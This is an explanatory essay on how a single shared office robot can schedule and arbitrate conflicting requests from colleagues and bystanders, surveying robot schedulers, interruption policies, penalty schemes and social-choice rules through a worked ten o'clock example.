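# How one robot should handle conflicting requests from people who share an office or building

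## How people sharing one robot come into conflict

A shared service robot is a wheeled machine that finds its own way around a building and does small jobs, such as fetching a printout, carrying a parcel, guiding a visitor to a meeting room or cleaning a kitchen. People request it through a web page or an app, or stop it in the corridor and tell it what they want. Most need it for only a few minutes a day, so a whole floor can share one robot, but sooner or later two people will want it at the same time.

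Naver, a South Korean internet company, has run robot deliveries since 2022 at 1784, its second headquarters. The building has more than one hundred robots, according to NAVER LABS's *Multi-Robot, Multi-Service, Multi-Floor* (2024), and the deliveries serve over 3,000 employees, according to NAVER LABS's *NAVER 1784* (2025). Lee (2026), in *Naver’s “Rookie,” the Robot That Traveled 1,784 Miles*, reported about 80,000 uses in four years and some frustration among employees when the company suspended the service for two months in the summer of 2026. That is about 80 uses a day over roughly 1,000 working days, a light load for a fleet. But lunchboxes are all due around noon, and Naver's central control system then moves robots over from coffee and parcel deliveries. A floor with a single robot has no other robot to reassign, so someone has to wait.

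Shared machines caused conflicts before robots did. The literature review *Conflict detection and resolution in home and building automation systems* describes users of the same automated building whose intentions often clash. A robot's location adds another source of conflict, because while the robot is in one corridor, it is absent from the others and people nearby can hear it.

### Four people at ten o'clock

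Suppose one robot stands idle on an office floor at 10:00, when three requests reach it together. A fourth person has sent it nothing.

| Person | Wish | Robot time, travel included | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | a printout | 4 minutes | none given |
| Omar | a guide for his visitor | 10 minutes | must start by 10:10 |
| Chen | a parcel moved | 20 minutes | none given; the route passes Dara's door |
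| Dara | quiet outside her room | none | until 10:30 |

The three jobs take 34 minutes in total. If Chen's parcel goes first, Omar's visitor waits until 10:20 at the earliest, which is ten minutes too late. If Maya and Omar go first, in either order, both are done by 10:14. The robot can then take the parcel at once and deliver it at 10:34, but it will probably pass Dara's door while she still wants quiet. If the robot waits until 10:30 instead, it respects every limit in the table, but it stands idle for 16 minutes and the parcel arrives at 10:50. The robot has no way to determine whether Chen would mind the delay.

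An *errand* is a single request with a place, a duration and usually a time limit. Its *time window* runs from the earliest to the latest time it may start, which for Omar's errand is 10:00 to 10:10. A *standing rule* is a wish that applies until somebody withdraws it, such as no robot noise before noon. Maya, Omar and Chen are *principals*, people whose requests or wishes the robot is there to serve. Dara is a *bystander*, someone who is affected by the robot but has asked it for nothing.

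Research on robots in public places defines bystanders by intention. *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020), a workshop proposal in human-robot interaction, calls them "incidentally copresent persons". *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025), a field study of robots in city streets, counts people as bystanders if they had no prior intention to engage with the robot. The distinction is less stable in an office, where a bystander such as Dara may well order coffee from the same robot at eleven. If an office manager enters "no robot outside Dara's room before 10:30" in the settings, Dara's wish becomes a standing rule and she becomes a principal, although the noise at her door bothers her as much as before.

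### Time, noise, space and rules

Scheduling conflicts arise when two errands need the robot at the same time. Maya's and Omar's errands conflict only mildly, since either can go first without breaking the other's time limit. Omar's and Chen's conflict seriously, because the parcel run takes twice as long as Omar's whole window. A conflict can also begin partway through a job. *COMMET* (2025), a system for home robots that encounter people while working, has a separate category for a person who tries to command a robot already busy with a task. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) centers on this kind of interruption, in which a robot in a shopping mall is guiding Alice and her small child to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks it the way to the pharmacy.

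*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models control a robot in simulated households, distinguishes requests that conflict from those that are only made at the same time. If one resident wants a book and another wants a mug, the robot only has to remember who asked for what. Requests conflict when serving one person leaves the other worse off.

A shared robot's noise disturbs people who are not waiting to use it, and reordering the queue helps them only by chance. In the pilot study *OfficeMate* (2025), some office workers worried that an assistant robot's noise would disturb the office, and one worried that it would tell jokes at the wrong moment. Some of the noise is deliberate, as in *Dynamic User Task Scheduling for Mobile Robots* (Coltin, Veloso and Ventura, 2011), where the CoBot office robots spoke each new destination aloud. This is useful to people standing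 in the way but disturbs anyone on the telephone.

Corridors, doorways and lifts have little space, and people's rooms are private. Naver's engineers built a separate lift for robots, with ten carriers on 128 metres of vertical rail, because employees crowd the ordinary lifts when they arrive, go to lunch and leave. Few buildings can copy that, so the robot usually has to get past people, and it is poor at the small exchanges people use to get past each other. Abe and Colombino (2024), in *Encounters with indoor delivery robots*, studied video from an office building with a delivery fleet and found very little mutual engagement when robots and bystanders met by chance. Kim and colleagues test a similar encounter, in which a resident on a call blocks a doorway. The robot should ask to squeeze past and then finish its errand. It fails if it pushes through or waits forever.

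The fourth kind of conflict is between a request and a standing rule. One household in Kim and colleagues' benchmark allows no loudspeakers between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., and at 11:10 p.m. a resident asks for the television news. The right response is to turn on the television with captions and no sound. The robot fails if it breaks the rule or refuses the request. Many real conflicts could probably be resolved this way once somebody asked what the rule was for. The rest pose a problem that doesn't arise when two people make conflicting requests in person, because whoever made the rule may be absent or may have stopped caring about it months ago.

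One event can involve several kinds of conflict. Chen's parcel errand conflicts with Dara's wish for quiet, in a corridor they both need, and a relevant rule in the robot's settings would make it a rule conflict too. Classifying conflicts matters mainly because the remedies differ. Muting the robot's voice may be enough if its speech disturbs Dara, but it won't help if the problem is wheel noise.

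### Why obedience is not enough

"Do what you are told" is a workable rule for a robot with one principal. With two, the rule may not determine what the robot should do, because carrying out one request exactly can rule out the other. Obeying the most recent request works badly, since the robot will leave Omar's visitor in the corridor when Chen speaks. *First come, first served* also works badly. If Chen's message arrives one second before Omar's, the robot will deal with a parcel that has no deadline while the visitor misses his time window. Neither rule helps Dara, who has given no order.

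Stegner, Porfirio and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain*, expect the same failure in assisted living. Their scenarios are fictional but draw on months of work with residents and caregivers in one such facility. In one scenario, a robot is refilling water glasses when a resident falls. The caregiver who goes to help needs the robot to tell another, very anxious resident that her shower will be late. If the robot handled requests in the order they arrived, it would deliver that message only after refilling the last glass.

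In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, a robot fails if it simply carries out one resident's request when that conflicts with another's wishes. It has to name the person affected and propose a compromise, an order of service or a refusal. In one episode, Margaret asks the robot to leave an open notebook where it is, and Arthur then asks for it so that he can check a departure time. To pass, the robot must leave the notebook in place, explain why, and offer an alternative, such as letting Arthur read it where it lies. Current AI models do relatively poorly on such cases. All fourteen models tested, including one that Kim and colleagues trained themselves, scored lowest on the part of the benchmark devoted to several people at once. The best, GPT-6 Astra, passed 77% of those episodes, compared with 83.5% overall. That part also covers matters such as keeping a surprise secret, so its scores only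 roughly measure how well a model handles conflicting requests.

What obedience leaves out is some account of how much each outcome matters to each person. The usual device is *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for one person. Turning several people's preferences into one decision by a stated rule is *preference aggregation*. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, put the two together for a robot that acts on behalf of *N* people. Person *i* has a private reward function *Rᵢ*, which assigns a utility to each situation, and the robot should maximise

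*R* = *W*(*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ),

where *n* = *N* and *W* is the aggregation rule, for example the sum of everyone's rewards or the reward of the worst-off person. With one person, the robot and the human want the same thing. With several, there is in general no action that suits everyone perfectly, so the designer has to choose a *W*, and each person has some reason to mislead the robot about their own *R*.

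### What a request leaves out

The robot does not observe the *R*s, and an ordinary request reveals little about them. Suppose the robot can send Chen's parcel at 10:14 or hold it until 10:30, and Dara rates the early departure 3 out of 10 and the late one 10. If Chen rates them 10 and 9, waiting barely affects him, and nearly any sensible rule would hold the parcel. The sum of the ratings favours holding it by 19 to 13, and the worst-off person's score favours it by 9 to 3. Now suppose a courier collects at 10:40. Chen's request is worded the same way, but his ratings become 10 and 0. The sum now favours leaving early by 13 to 10, and the worst-off person's score by 3 to 0.

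Booking forms seldom record how much an errand matters or what the asker would give up for somebody else. Users of the CoBot robots gave a task, a place and a time, which could be "as soon as possible", and Coltin and colleagues' system asked them to loosen their constraints only when no schedule would fit. A form like that also has no field for Dara's wish. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) distinguish positive preferences (what a person wants) from negative ones (what a person rejects), and say that research on robots has largely overlooked the negative kind.

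Researchers have proposed several ways to supply the missing information. Stegner and colleagues would attach urgency and priority to each task. Reichert and colleagues take them from a profile and a personal status that users enter in an app, and have the robot check certain emergencies, for instance by scanning a boarding pass. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) instead infer what people care about from what they choose to work on, which is possible if people must do enough of the work themselves. A tap on a phone takes no such effort, so it reveals much less. In *Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts*, Civit, Stower and colleagues (2024) add users' roles and the consequences of each choice to the factors that may matter, and list possible responses, from doing nothing to discussing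 the conflict with everyone.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Civit, Stower and their co-authors also wrote that nobody had yet explored conflicting preferences between two users of a robot. Researchers introducing their own method have some incentive to say this, but related work mostly supports the claim. Kim and colleagues simulate homes, Reichert and colleagues simulate a mall, and Stegner and colleagues discuss a care facility. Naver's building is a real office, but it has a fleet of robots. None of this work involves giving a single office robot conflicting requests from two colleagues and asking them what they thought of the result.

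Five kinds of evidence each address part of the problem. Working schedulers, such as Coltin and colleagues', can show that a robot can plan and carry out errands in a real building, but not whether the people who waited found the order fair. Theory can show what a rule guarantees, or cannot guarantee, for any group of people who fit its assumptions. Simulation can show how a procedure behaves over hundreds of cases, although simulated residents may not react as real people would, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge about their own benchmark. Controlled experiments can show which feature of a robot's decision makes people accept or resent it, but the participants usually won't have to keep sharing the robot afterward. Field observation, such as Abe and Colombino's video study, can show what people do around a robot on a working day, but so much happens at once that it is hard to tell why they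 do it.

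## How office robots schedule competing errands

Occupants of an office building at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh could book the CoBot robots on a web page, and Coltin and colleagues published the method that turned bookings into a timetable. They wanted a timetable that a robot could carry out and did not discuss fairness between occupants. But any timetable determines who waits, and their equations show how theirs did so.

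### From a booking to a timetable

A user logs in and picks one of three jobs: sending the robot to a room, having it move an object from one room to another, or driving it remotely as a video link. The user then chooses "as soon as possible" or a fixed time in ten-minute steps. A confirmation screen shows the planned start and estimated end. In the paper's example, Alice asks the robot at 6:35 p.m. to take a bottle of water from room 7705 to room 7005 as soon as possible, and the scheduler plans for it to reach 7705 at 6:38.

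The scheduler converts every request into a time window. An exact time becomes, in effect, a window with no width. For errand *i*, the program then has the window's opening *sᵢ* and its close *eᵢ*, the expected duration *dᵢ*, and the rooms where the errand begins and ends. It also has an estimate of the travel time between rooms. Write *travelᵢⱼ* for the drive from the end of errand *i* to the beginning of errand *j*. The unknown is the start time *tᵢ*, and the first constraint keeps it inside the window:

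*sᵢ* ≤ *tᵢ* ≤ *eᵢ*.

The robot does one errand at a time, so every pair of errands also needs an order. The variable *preᵢⱼ* equals 1 if *i* comes before *j*, and 0 if *j* comes first. Two more constraints keep the pair from overlapping:

*tᵢ* + *dᵢ* + *travelᵢⱼ* − *tⱼ* ≤ *M*(1 − *preᵢⱼ*)

*tⱼ* + *dⱼ* + *travelⱼᵢ* − *tᵢ* ≤ *M* · *preᵢⱼ*

Here *M* is a large constant. If *preᵢⱼ* is 1, the right side of the first line is zero, so errand *i* and the drive that follows it must end before errand *j* starts. The right side of the second line is then *M*, so that line has no effect if *M* is large enough. If *preᵢⱼ* is 0, the second line applies instead, so errand *j* and the drive that follows it must end before errand *i* starts.

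Coltin and colleagues set *M* to |*eⱼ* − *sᵢ*| in the first line and |*eᵢ* − *sⱼ*| in the second, but these values leave out durations and travel and can be too small. Suppose Omar's errand is *i* and Chen's is *j*, with times in minutes from 10:00 and travel included in the durations. Omar's window runs from 0 to 10 and Chen's opens at 0, so the constant in the second line is 10. With Omar first, that line still requires Chen's start plus 20, minus Omar's start, to be at most 10. Chen would then have to start at least ten minutes before Omar, which contradicts the order. Chen can't go first either, because Omar couldn't start until 20, after his window closes. The printed formula therefore rejects two errands that fit together easily. A safe constant for the second line is at least *eⱼ* + *dⱼ* + *travelⱼᵢ* − *sᵢ*. If all the windows close by 11:00, 80 minutes is enough for the example. The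 program that ran on the robots may well have used a larger constant than the paper gives.

Usually many timetables satisfy the constraints, and the program picks the one that minimises

Σ(*tᵢ* − *sᵢ*),

the total delay after the windows open. Since the openings are fixed, this comes to the same thing as minimising the sum of the start times. Coltin and colleagues mention two alternatives: minimising the distance driven, to spare the battery, or accepting the first timetable that works.

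This scheduling problem is a mixed integer program, meaning that some of its unknowns must be whole numbers, and no known method solves every such program quickly. Fifteen errands can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways. The program represents all of them with 15 start times and 105 order variables, one for each pair of errands, and it can drop the constraints for any pair whose time windows are too far apart to clash. Coltin and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems, each with 15 tasks lasting between two minutes and half an hour and time windows spread over four hours. Their solver settled 99% of them in under two seconds.

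The 99% of problems counted as settled include those proved to have no valid timetable, so the figure measures speed, not how many people would have got their errand done. If the durations were spread evenly over their range, 15 tasks would average four hours of work, not counting travel, and a fair number of the problems may have been impossible. When a problem takes too long to solve, Coltin and colleagues suggest declaring that no valid schedule exists. A user would then get the same refusal whether the request was impossible or merely hard to compute.

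The experimenters also tried the whole system on a real floor with 88 offices. The robot completed 37 of the 41 tasks booked through the web page. People stopped three tasks because something blocked the robot's path, and a low battery ended another. The robot drove 4.9 km in 138 minutes, or about three and a half minutes per task. The experimenters chose the rooms at random, so no occupant was waiting for a particular parcel.

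### The ten o'clock requests, solved

Maya's printout takes 4 minutes, Omar's visitor 10 and Chen's parcel 20. These errands can be done in only six orders, so the calculation is easy to do by hand. It does not yet include Dara's wish for quiet.

| Order | Maya starts | Omar starts | Chen starts | Sum | Omar's limit (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, Omar, Chen | 0 | 4 | 14 | 18 | met |
| Omar, Maya, Chen | 10 | 0 | 14 | 24 | met |
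| Maya, Chen, Omar | 0 | 24 | 4 | 28 | missed |
| Omar, Chen, Maya | 30 | 0 | 10 | 40 | met |
| Chen, Maya, Omar | 20 | 24 | 0 | 44 | missed |
| Chen, Omar, Maya | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 | missed |

The scheduler picks the first row. The robot finishes at 10:34 in every row, so the order changes only who waits.

This assumes that Omar can tell the program his real limit. The equations accept any time window, but the booking form has no field for one, so Omar has to enter an exact time even though he is more flexible, and he can delay others without meaning to. If he books 10:00, Maya has to follow him and the sum rises to 24. If he books 10:10, the robot serves Maya, waits six minutes and reaches Chen's parcel at 10:20, for a sum of 30.

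The schedule can account for Dara's wish only if somebody writes it as a constraint. The simplest way is to open Chen's window at 30. Maya and Omar still start at 0 and 4, Chen starts at 30, and the sum of the start times is 34. Under the other version of the objective, which measures delay from the opening of each window, the total falls from 18 minutes to 4 because Chen's delay now counts from 10:30. Both versions choose the same timetable, but a manager who looked only at the total delay would conclude that the robot had become more punctual, even though Chen waits 16 minutes longer.

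The constraint also only approximates what Dara wants. She wants no robot at her door before 10:30 but doesn't mind one elsewhere. If her door is eight minutes into the parcel run, the robot could leave at 10:22 without disturbing her. But the equations contain travel times and no positions along the route, so whoever enters the rule has to express her request as a limit on the run's start time, and will probably set it later than necessary.

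### Who waits and who gets a refusal

Minimising the sum of start times puts short errands first. When two errands are next to each other in the queue, the first delays the second by its own length, so the sum is smaller with the shorter one in front. If time windows and travel don't interfere, swapping neighbours until no swap helps orders the queue from shortest to longest. Maya goes first only because a printout is quick. Shorter travel times give a similar advantage to people whose offices are near the robot.

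Minimizing the sum of waits is sensible if a minute's wait is equally bad for everyone, but it consistently disadvantages people with long errands. Suppose that at 10:13, just before the robot turns to Chen's parcel, five more colleagues each ask for a four-minute job. To keep the sum as small as possible, the robot now leaves with the parcel last, at 10:34. Further short requests could delay it indefinitely, because Chen gave no end to his time window. Other objectives would protect him better, including several from the theory of combining people's wishes.

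The program reschedules every errand when a new request arrives. If no timetable fits them all, it rejects the new request, and the person may try again with looser limits. Earlier bookings therefore keep their windows, though not necessarily their exact times. Suppose Chen booked the robot yesterday to carry a parcel at exactly 10:00, and at 9:55 Omar asks it to guide a visitor between 10:00 and 10:10. The program rejects Omar's request without asking Chen whether the parcel could wait. If Chen had given a window from 10:00 to 11:00, the program would have scheduled his parcel after the visitor. Because only flexible bookings can be moved, people have a reason to claim less flexibility than they have. Claiming too little risks a refusal, but only for those who book late.

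The program must satisfy every constraint someone enters, regardless of the consequences. It will hold the parcel for 16 minutes to keep Dara's corridor quiet, and would hold it for six hours if the rule ran until 4 p.m.

Errands can also take longer than planned because CoBot waits at a door until somebody loads or unloads it and presses "Done" on its screen. The length of an errand therefore depends partly on the person who asked for it. If nobody presses the button for Maya's printout until 10:11, CoBot misses Omar's window. Serving Omar first would remove that risk and add only six minutes to the sum, but the objective has no term for risk.

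After an overrun the program builds a new timetable, and Coltin and colleagues note that "some of the tasks may need to be abandoned". They give no rule for choosing which. The equations don't provide one either, because when the errands don't all fit, no timetable satisfies the constraints and there is nothing left to minimise. A programmer therefore has to choose a rule, perhaps without noticing that it decides whose errand matters least. Keeping as many errands as possible would again put Chen at a disadvantage, since dropping his parcel makes room for five printouts. Another option is to drop the most recent booking.

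### Picking up a second errand on the way

CoBot's scheduler treats each errand as a single block, so the robot finishes one before starting the next. A robot with a basket could instead collect Maya's printout while taking Chen's parcel past the printer. This is *task interleaving*, doing part of one person's errand in the middle of another's.

Carnegie Mellon had an office robot that worked this way more than a decade before Coltin and colleagues' paper. *Interleaving Planning and Robot Execution for Asynchronous User Requests* (Haigh and Veloso, 1998) describes ROGUE, a planning program for a robot called Xavier. ROGUE accepted new requests while the robot was working and chose its next task by the errands' priority and compatibility. Haigh gives the rules in a doctoral thesis, *Situation-Dependent Learning for Interleaved Planning and Robot Execution* (1998), and rejects first come, first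 served because it misses chances to combine errands.

ROGUE gives each errand a score:

Priority = PersonRank + TaskRank + DeadlineRank.

PersonRank depends on the user's position in the department, and TaskRank on the type of request. DeadlineRank depends on the current time. Let *t*₁ be the latest time the robot could start the errand and still meet the deadline, and let *t*₀ be *t*₁ minus the errand's expected duration. DeadlineRank rises linearly from zero at *t*₀ to a fixed maximum at *t*₁, and is zero at all other times.

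In the example, Omar's errand must finish by 10:20, so his *t*₀ is 10:00 and his *t*₁ is 10:10. Maya and Chen gave no deadline, so ROGUE's request form sets theirs to one hour after the request. Chen's score starts to climb at 10:20 and Maya's at 10:52. At 10:00 all three have a DeadlineRank of zero, so their order depends only on who they are and what kind of errand they want. If Chen is a professor and Omar a student, Chen's parcel comes first. Omar's score then rises and may overtake Chen's before 10:10, depending on how large the maximum DeadlineRank is compared with a professor's rank. If it doesn't, his DeadlineRank drops back to zero, and ROGUE deletes the errand when its deadline passes at 10:20.

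Haigh says the deletion keeps the robot from eventually attempting even an extremely low-priority task after everything else. When CoBot refuses a request, it does so at booking, when the person may still have time to carry the parcel by hand. ROGUE accepts every request, so a person of low rank may find out only at the deadline that nothing is coming, but it doesn't let a trivial booking made yesterday block an urgent one made today.

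Priority matters less when two errands lie along the same route. ROGUE adds a lower-priority errand to a more important one if the detour stays below a fixed threshold. If several people on one corridor want their mail, the robot delivers it all in one trip. When several actions are ready to carry out, it generally chooses the nearest.

Haigh describes a case with two users. While the robot is driving to room 5303 to collect one person's mail, the other person sends a higher-priority request for a fax in room 5311. Both items must go to room 5313. ROGUE lets the robot finish its drive to 5303. Since it is already there, the robot collects the mail, then picks up the fax and delivers both. The second user waits for one extra pickup, but the robot doesn't have to come back for the mail.

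Haigh acknowledges that the method can go wrong in two ways. The robot may accept so many small detours that it fails at the main errand, or increasingly important requests may keep arriving so that it finishes nothing. She proposes preset thresholds for both problems and says that the second had not come up in practice. However, the system had seen little practical use. Xavier had made deliveries for several users, but it couldn't ride the lift unaided, the department did not use ROGUE generally, and most of the testing took place in a simulator. ROGUE's design closely fits the case of two colleagues with conflicting requests and one office robot, but the work offers very little evidence about how colleagues responded to it. Experiments are needed to show whether people accept a detour made for somebody else.

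### Interrupting a job that has begun

The easiest policy is to make newcomers wait. In *A simultaneous robot service scheme for Multi-users*, Lee, An and colleagues (2015) used this policy in a robot that greets people, tells them the weather and shows video clips. If a second person comes up while the robot is busy, it shows the words "wait a moment", puts their request in a queue and finishes with the first person. This works well enough when each service lasts a few seconds, but it would work badly for a newcomer if the robot had just set off on a 20-minute parcel delivery.

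The software of STRANDS, a European research project on robots that run for long periods, includes the opposite policy. According to STRANDS's *Task Executive*, a program can "demand" a task, which stops the current one at once. The scheduler then builds a new timetable around the demanded task and puts the interrupted one back in if it still fits. A task can also set itself as uninterruptible and change that setting while it runs. The risk falls on the person whose errand is already under way, rather than on the newcomer as with CoBot, so it matters a great deal who may make a demand.

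In *Prudent management of interruptible tasks executed by a service robot*, Dudek (2021) considers a robot whose users do not coordinate their requests. His framework, TaskER, which he first published with Tomasz Winiarski in 2020, makes the robot weigh switching errands against continuing the current one. Each errand consists of stages, some of which the robot may suspend and some of which it must finish first. Before it switches, the robot has to leave things safe, for example by turning off a cooker it has turned on.

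Dudek's main test concerns a retirement home, where a robot guides residents and checks on people who may have fallen. A fall always takes precedence over guiding. When two errands are of the same type, the robot adds up three penalties for switching: doing the new errand now, finishing the old one afterwards, and keeping the first person waiting in the meantime. It then adds up the corresponding penalties for finishing the old errand first. It switches only if the first total is less than 90% of the second, presumably to avoid running back and forth for small gains. For guiding, the penalties depend on how long the person will have to stand and sit, weighted by their state of health.

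In the simulated scenario, the robot sets out to guide John, then turns towards Alice because serving her first has become more efficient. Meanwhile, John walks part of the way to his destination, which shortens his errand, so the robot turns back to him. While guiding him, it learns that Peter has fallen. It stops, apologises to John and asks him not to follow. On the way to Peter, it learns that Sara has fallen too and goes to her instead. It removes Peter from its list after receiving a message that he is fine. It then returns to John, apologises again, and serves Alice last.

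The robot is programmed to apologise before leaving if it has already greeted somebody. Otherwise, it saves its data and goes. Alice therefore hears nothing, although she waits longest, partly because John decided to start walking. An office version would need a way to tell people in Alice's position what was happening, since they can't see that the robot had been on its way.

The switching procedure ran more than 80 times in simulation, and Dudek played through a similar scenario with a real robot and people. These trials show that the robot can suspend and resume errands in an orderly way, but they didn't measure whether the people thought the order was right. Few offices have an errand that takes priority as clearly as responding to a fall.

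TaskER also lets a designer replace the scheduling rule without rewriting the errands. In a second test, with a robot that fetches objects, Dudek used a much simpler rule. Falls still come first, but errands of the same type run in order of arrival and never interrupt each other. The choice between the rules depends on what the people in the building want. *TaBSA* (Dudek, Giełdowski and colleagues, 2024) proposes a benchmark for comparing scheduling algorithms on robots that have both wheels and an arm, in places where people move about and objects are not always where the robot expects them.

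When people stop a robot in the corridor, the scheduler first has to identify what they are asking for. Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, use large language models to interpret what users say to a robot, including during a task. Some of these remarks correct or refine the current job, and a shared robot needs to distinguish them from competing requests. "Take it to the third floor instead" changes an errand if Chen says it about his own parcel, but it is a competing request if anyone else says it. A robot that mistook that request for a correction would drop Chen's errand without comparing the two.

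### Putting a price on lateness

Hospitals have the same problem on a larger scale, with many requests, several robots and deadlines of very different importance. *HMR-ODTA* (Verma, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) schedules a mixed team of robots that takes requests from doctors, nurses and patients. Some requests are worthless after their deadline, while others can be completed late with a penalty. The scheduler tries to complete as many requests as possible and keep the total penalty low.

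The robots divide the work by auction. When a request arrives, one robot acts as auctioneer, and each robot works out a bid from its own timetable, its remaining energy and what it can carry. A robot that can't accommodate the request bids infinity, and the best bid wins. Verma and colleagues compared the method in simulation with two earlier ones. They report that it cut penalties by nearly 63% with 40 to 160 requests, and by about 50% with 160 to 280.

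On a floor with one robot, the auction would have only one bidder, so it would have no effect. The penalties would still be useful, because they let the robot weigh a wish that CoBot's scheduler would have to treat as a fixed requirement. Suppose that passing Dara's door before 10:30 adds a penalty of *p* minutes to the sum of start times. Sending the parcel at 10:14 then scores 18 + *p*, and waiting until 10:30 scores 34, so the robot waits only if *p* is more than 16. Somebody still has to choose *p*, and Dara would benefit from a high value while Chen would benefit from a low one.

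Adding up penalties also ignores how delays are distributed among people. If every late minute adds the same penalty, a schedule that serves three people five minutes late each scores the same as one that serves one person fifteen minutes late. The total would not show whether the same person was served late every day, for instance because their office is at the far end of the building.

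## Ways to combine several people's wishes into one decision

A scheduler that minimises total delay already combines people's wishes, by adding up the delay each person faces. Other ways of combining the same wishes can lead the robot to a different decision.

Suppose it is 10:14 again. Chen's parcel fills the robot's tray, and Maya and Omar have each booked another small job that must wait until the tray is free. Dara still wants quiet until 10:30. The robot can take the parcel past her door now, wait until 10:30, or set off now on a slow detour that avoids her door but stays within earshot. Each person rates each option from 0 to 10, and we assume for now that everyone rates honestly.

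| Option | Maya | Omar | Chen | Dara | First choices | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the parcel now | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 29 | 1 | 810 |
| Wait until 10:30 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 24 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Slow detour now | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 625 |

A *majority vote* picks the option that more than half of the people prefer to each of the others. Moving now wins three to one against either alternative. It also has the highest *sum of utilities*. The *max-min rule*, also called least misery, picks the option with the highest utility for its worst-off person, which is the detour. The *Nash product* rule picks the option with the largest product of everyone's utilities, which is waiting.

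The sum gives everyone's points equal weight. Compared with waiting, moving now lowers Dara's rating by nine points and raises the other three ratings by a total of 14, so the robot moves. The product depends on proportional changes instead. Waiting makes Dara's rating 10 times what it would be if the robot moved now, Maya's and Omar's five ninths, and Chen's two fifths. Together, these changes raise the product by about 23%, so the robot waits. Under this rule, a rating of zero acts as a veto because it makes the whole product zero.

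Max-min depends only on the lowest rating. If waiting gave Maya, Omar and Dara 10 points each and Chen 4, the rule would still choose the detour, where all four get 5. A less strict way to protect the worst-off person is to add the square roots of the ratings, so that an extra point counts for more when it goes to someone with a low rating. In the original example, moving now still wins under that rule, by 10.2 to 9.6. Multiplying the ratings is equivalent to adding their logarithms, which favours low ratings more strongly, so the robot waits.

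### What a point means

All three numerical rules rely on ratings to show how much each option matters to a person, but people may use a scale differently. Suppose Dara had rated the options from 0 to 20. Her ratings would double to 2, 20 and 10, even though each option would affect her exactly as before.

| Option | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the parcel now | 30 | 2 | 1,620 |
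| Wait until 10:30 | 34 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Slow detour now | 25 | 5 | 1,250 |

The sum now favours waiting. The product's ranking stays the same, because doubling one person's numbers doubles every product. Max-min still picks the detour, but its choice can also change with the scale Dara uses. If she halved her original numbers instead, the lowest ratings would be 0.5 for moving, 4 for waiting and 2.5 for the detour, and the robot would wait. Dara can therefore get the robot to wait by raising her numbers under the sum or lowering them under max-min.

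The product depends on where each person's scale starts. If we add one point to each of Dara's original ratings, moving now wins by 1,620 to 1,100, while the ranking by sum stays the same. The product comes from bargaining theory, where zero is what each person gets if they fail to agree. For Maya, zero might be a floor without a robot. That baseline doesn't work for Dara, because a floor without a robot is as quiet as she could wish, so every option would leave her at zero or below. The product therefore suits principals better than bystanders.

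The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* classifies rules by which comparisons between people they require. Max-min requires comparing levels, such as whether Dara at 1 is worse off than Chen at 4. The sum requires comparing gains and losses, such as whether a point gained by Dara is worth a point lost by Maya. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, thought neither comparison made sense because he regarded utility as "a psychic magnitude" in one person's mind. Later theorists have been more willing to accept such comparisons. They are easier to defend if the numbers measure something outside people's heads, such as minutes waited. But if a courier collects at 10:40, minutes waited would not measure what matters to Chen, which is meeting that deadline.

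One apparent remedy is to rescale everyone's ratings so that their favourite option scores 10 and their least favourite 0. In the example, the sum then favours moving now by 30 to 10. But every option now has a zero from somebody, so max-min and the product both produce a three-way tie. The encyclopedia also reports the objection that rescaling may be unfair when some people have expensive tastes, because it isn't obvious that a person satisfied only by caviar is as badly off without it as a modest eater is without cheap food. A colleague who couldn't bear any noise at any hour would raise the same problem in an office.

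### Voting on quiet hours

A vote avoids these comparisons because it ignores how strongly people feel. Majority rule also has a strong theoretical defence when there are two options, such as quiet before 10:00 or no quiet hours. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: it handles every pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and ensures that a switch towards an option never harms that option and always breaks a tie in its favour. An office may prefer to favour one option, for instance by requiring two thirds of the votes before the robot may break the quiet.

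With three options, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose the office will keep one part of the day quiet, and three people vote on which. Maya ranks the morning first, then midday, then the afternoon. Omar ranks midday first, then the afternoon, then the morning. Chen ranks the afternoon first, then the morning, then midday. The morning beats midday, midday beats the afternoon, and the afternoon beats the morning, each by two votes to one. Whichever period the office chooses, a majority would prefer a different one.

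Arrow's theorem shows that the trouble extends well beyond majority voting. It concerns any procedure that takes everyone's rankings of a fixed set of options and derives a group preference from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
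- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

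Under the theorem, no procedure can satisfy all five conditions when two or more people rank more than two options. An office may still agree on quiet hours, and some voting methods may work for the preferences people actually have. The theorem applies only to procedures that use rankings alone. If comparisons between people are meaningful, both the sum and max-min can satisfy the corresponding conditions.

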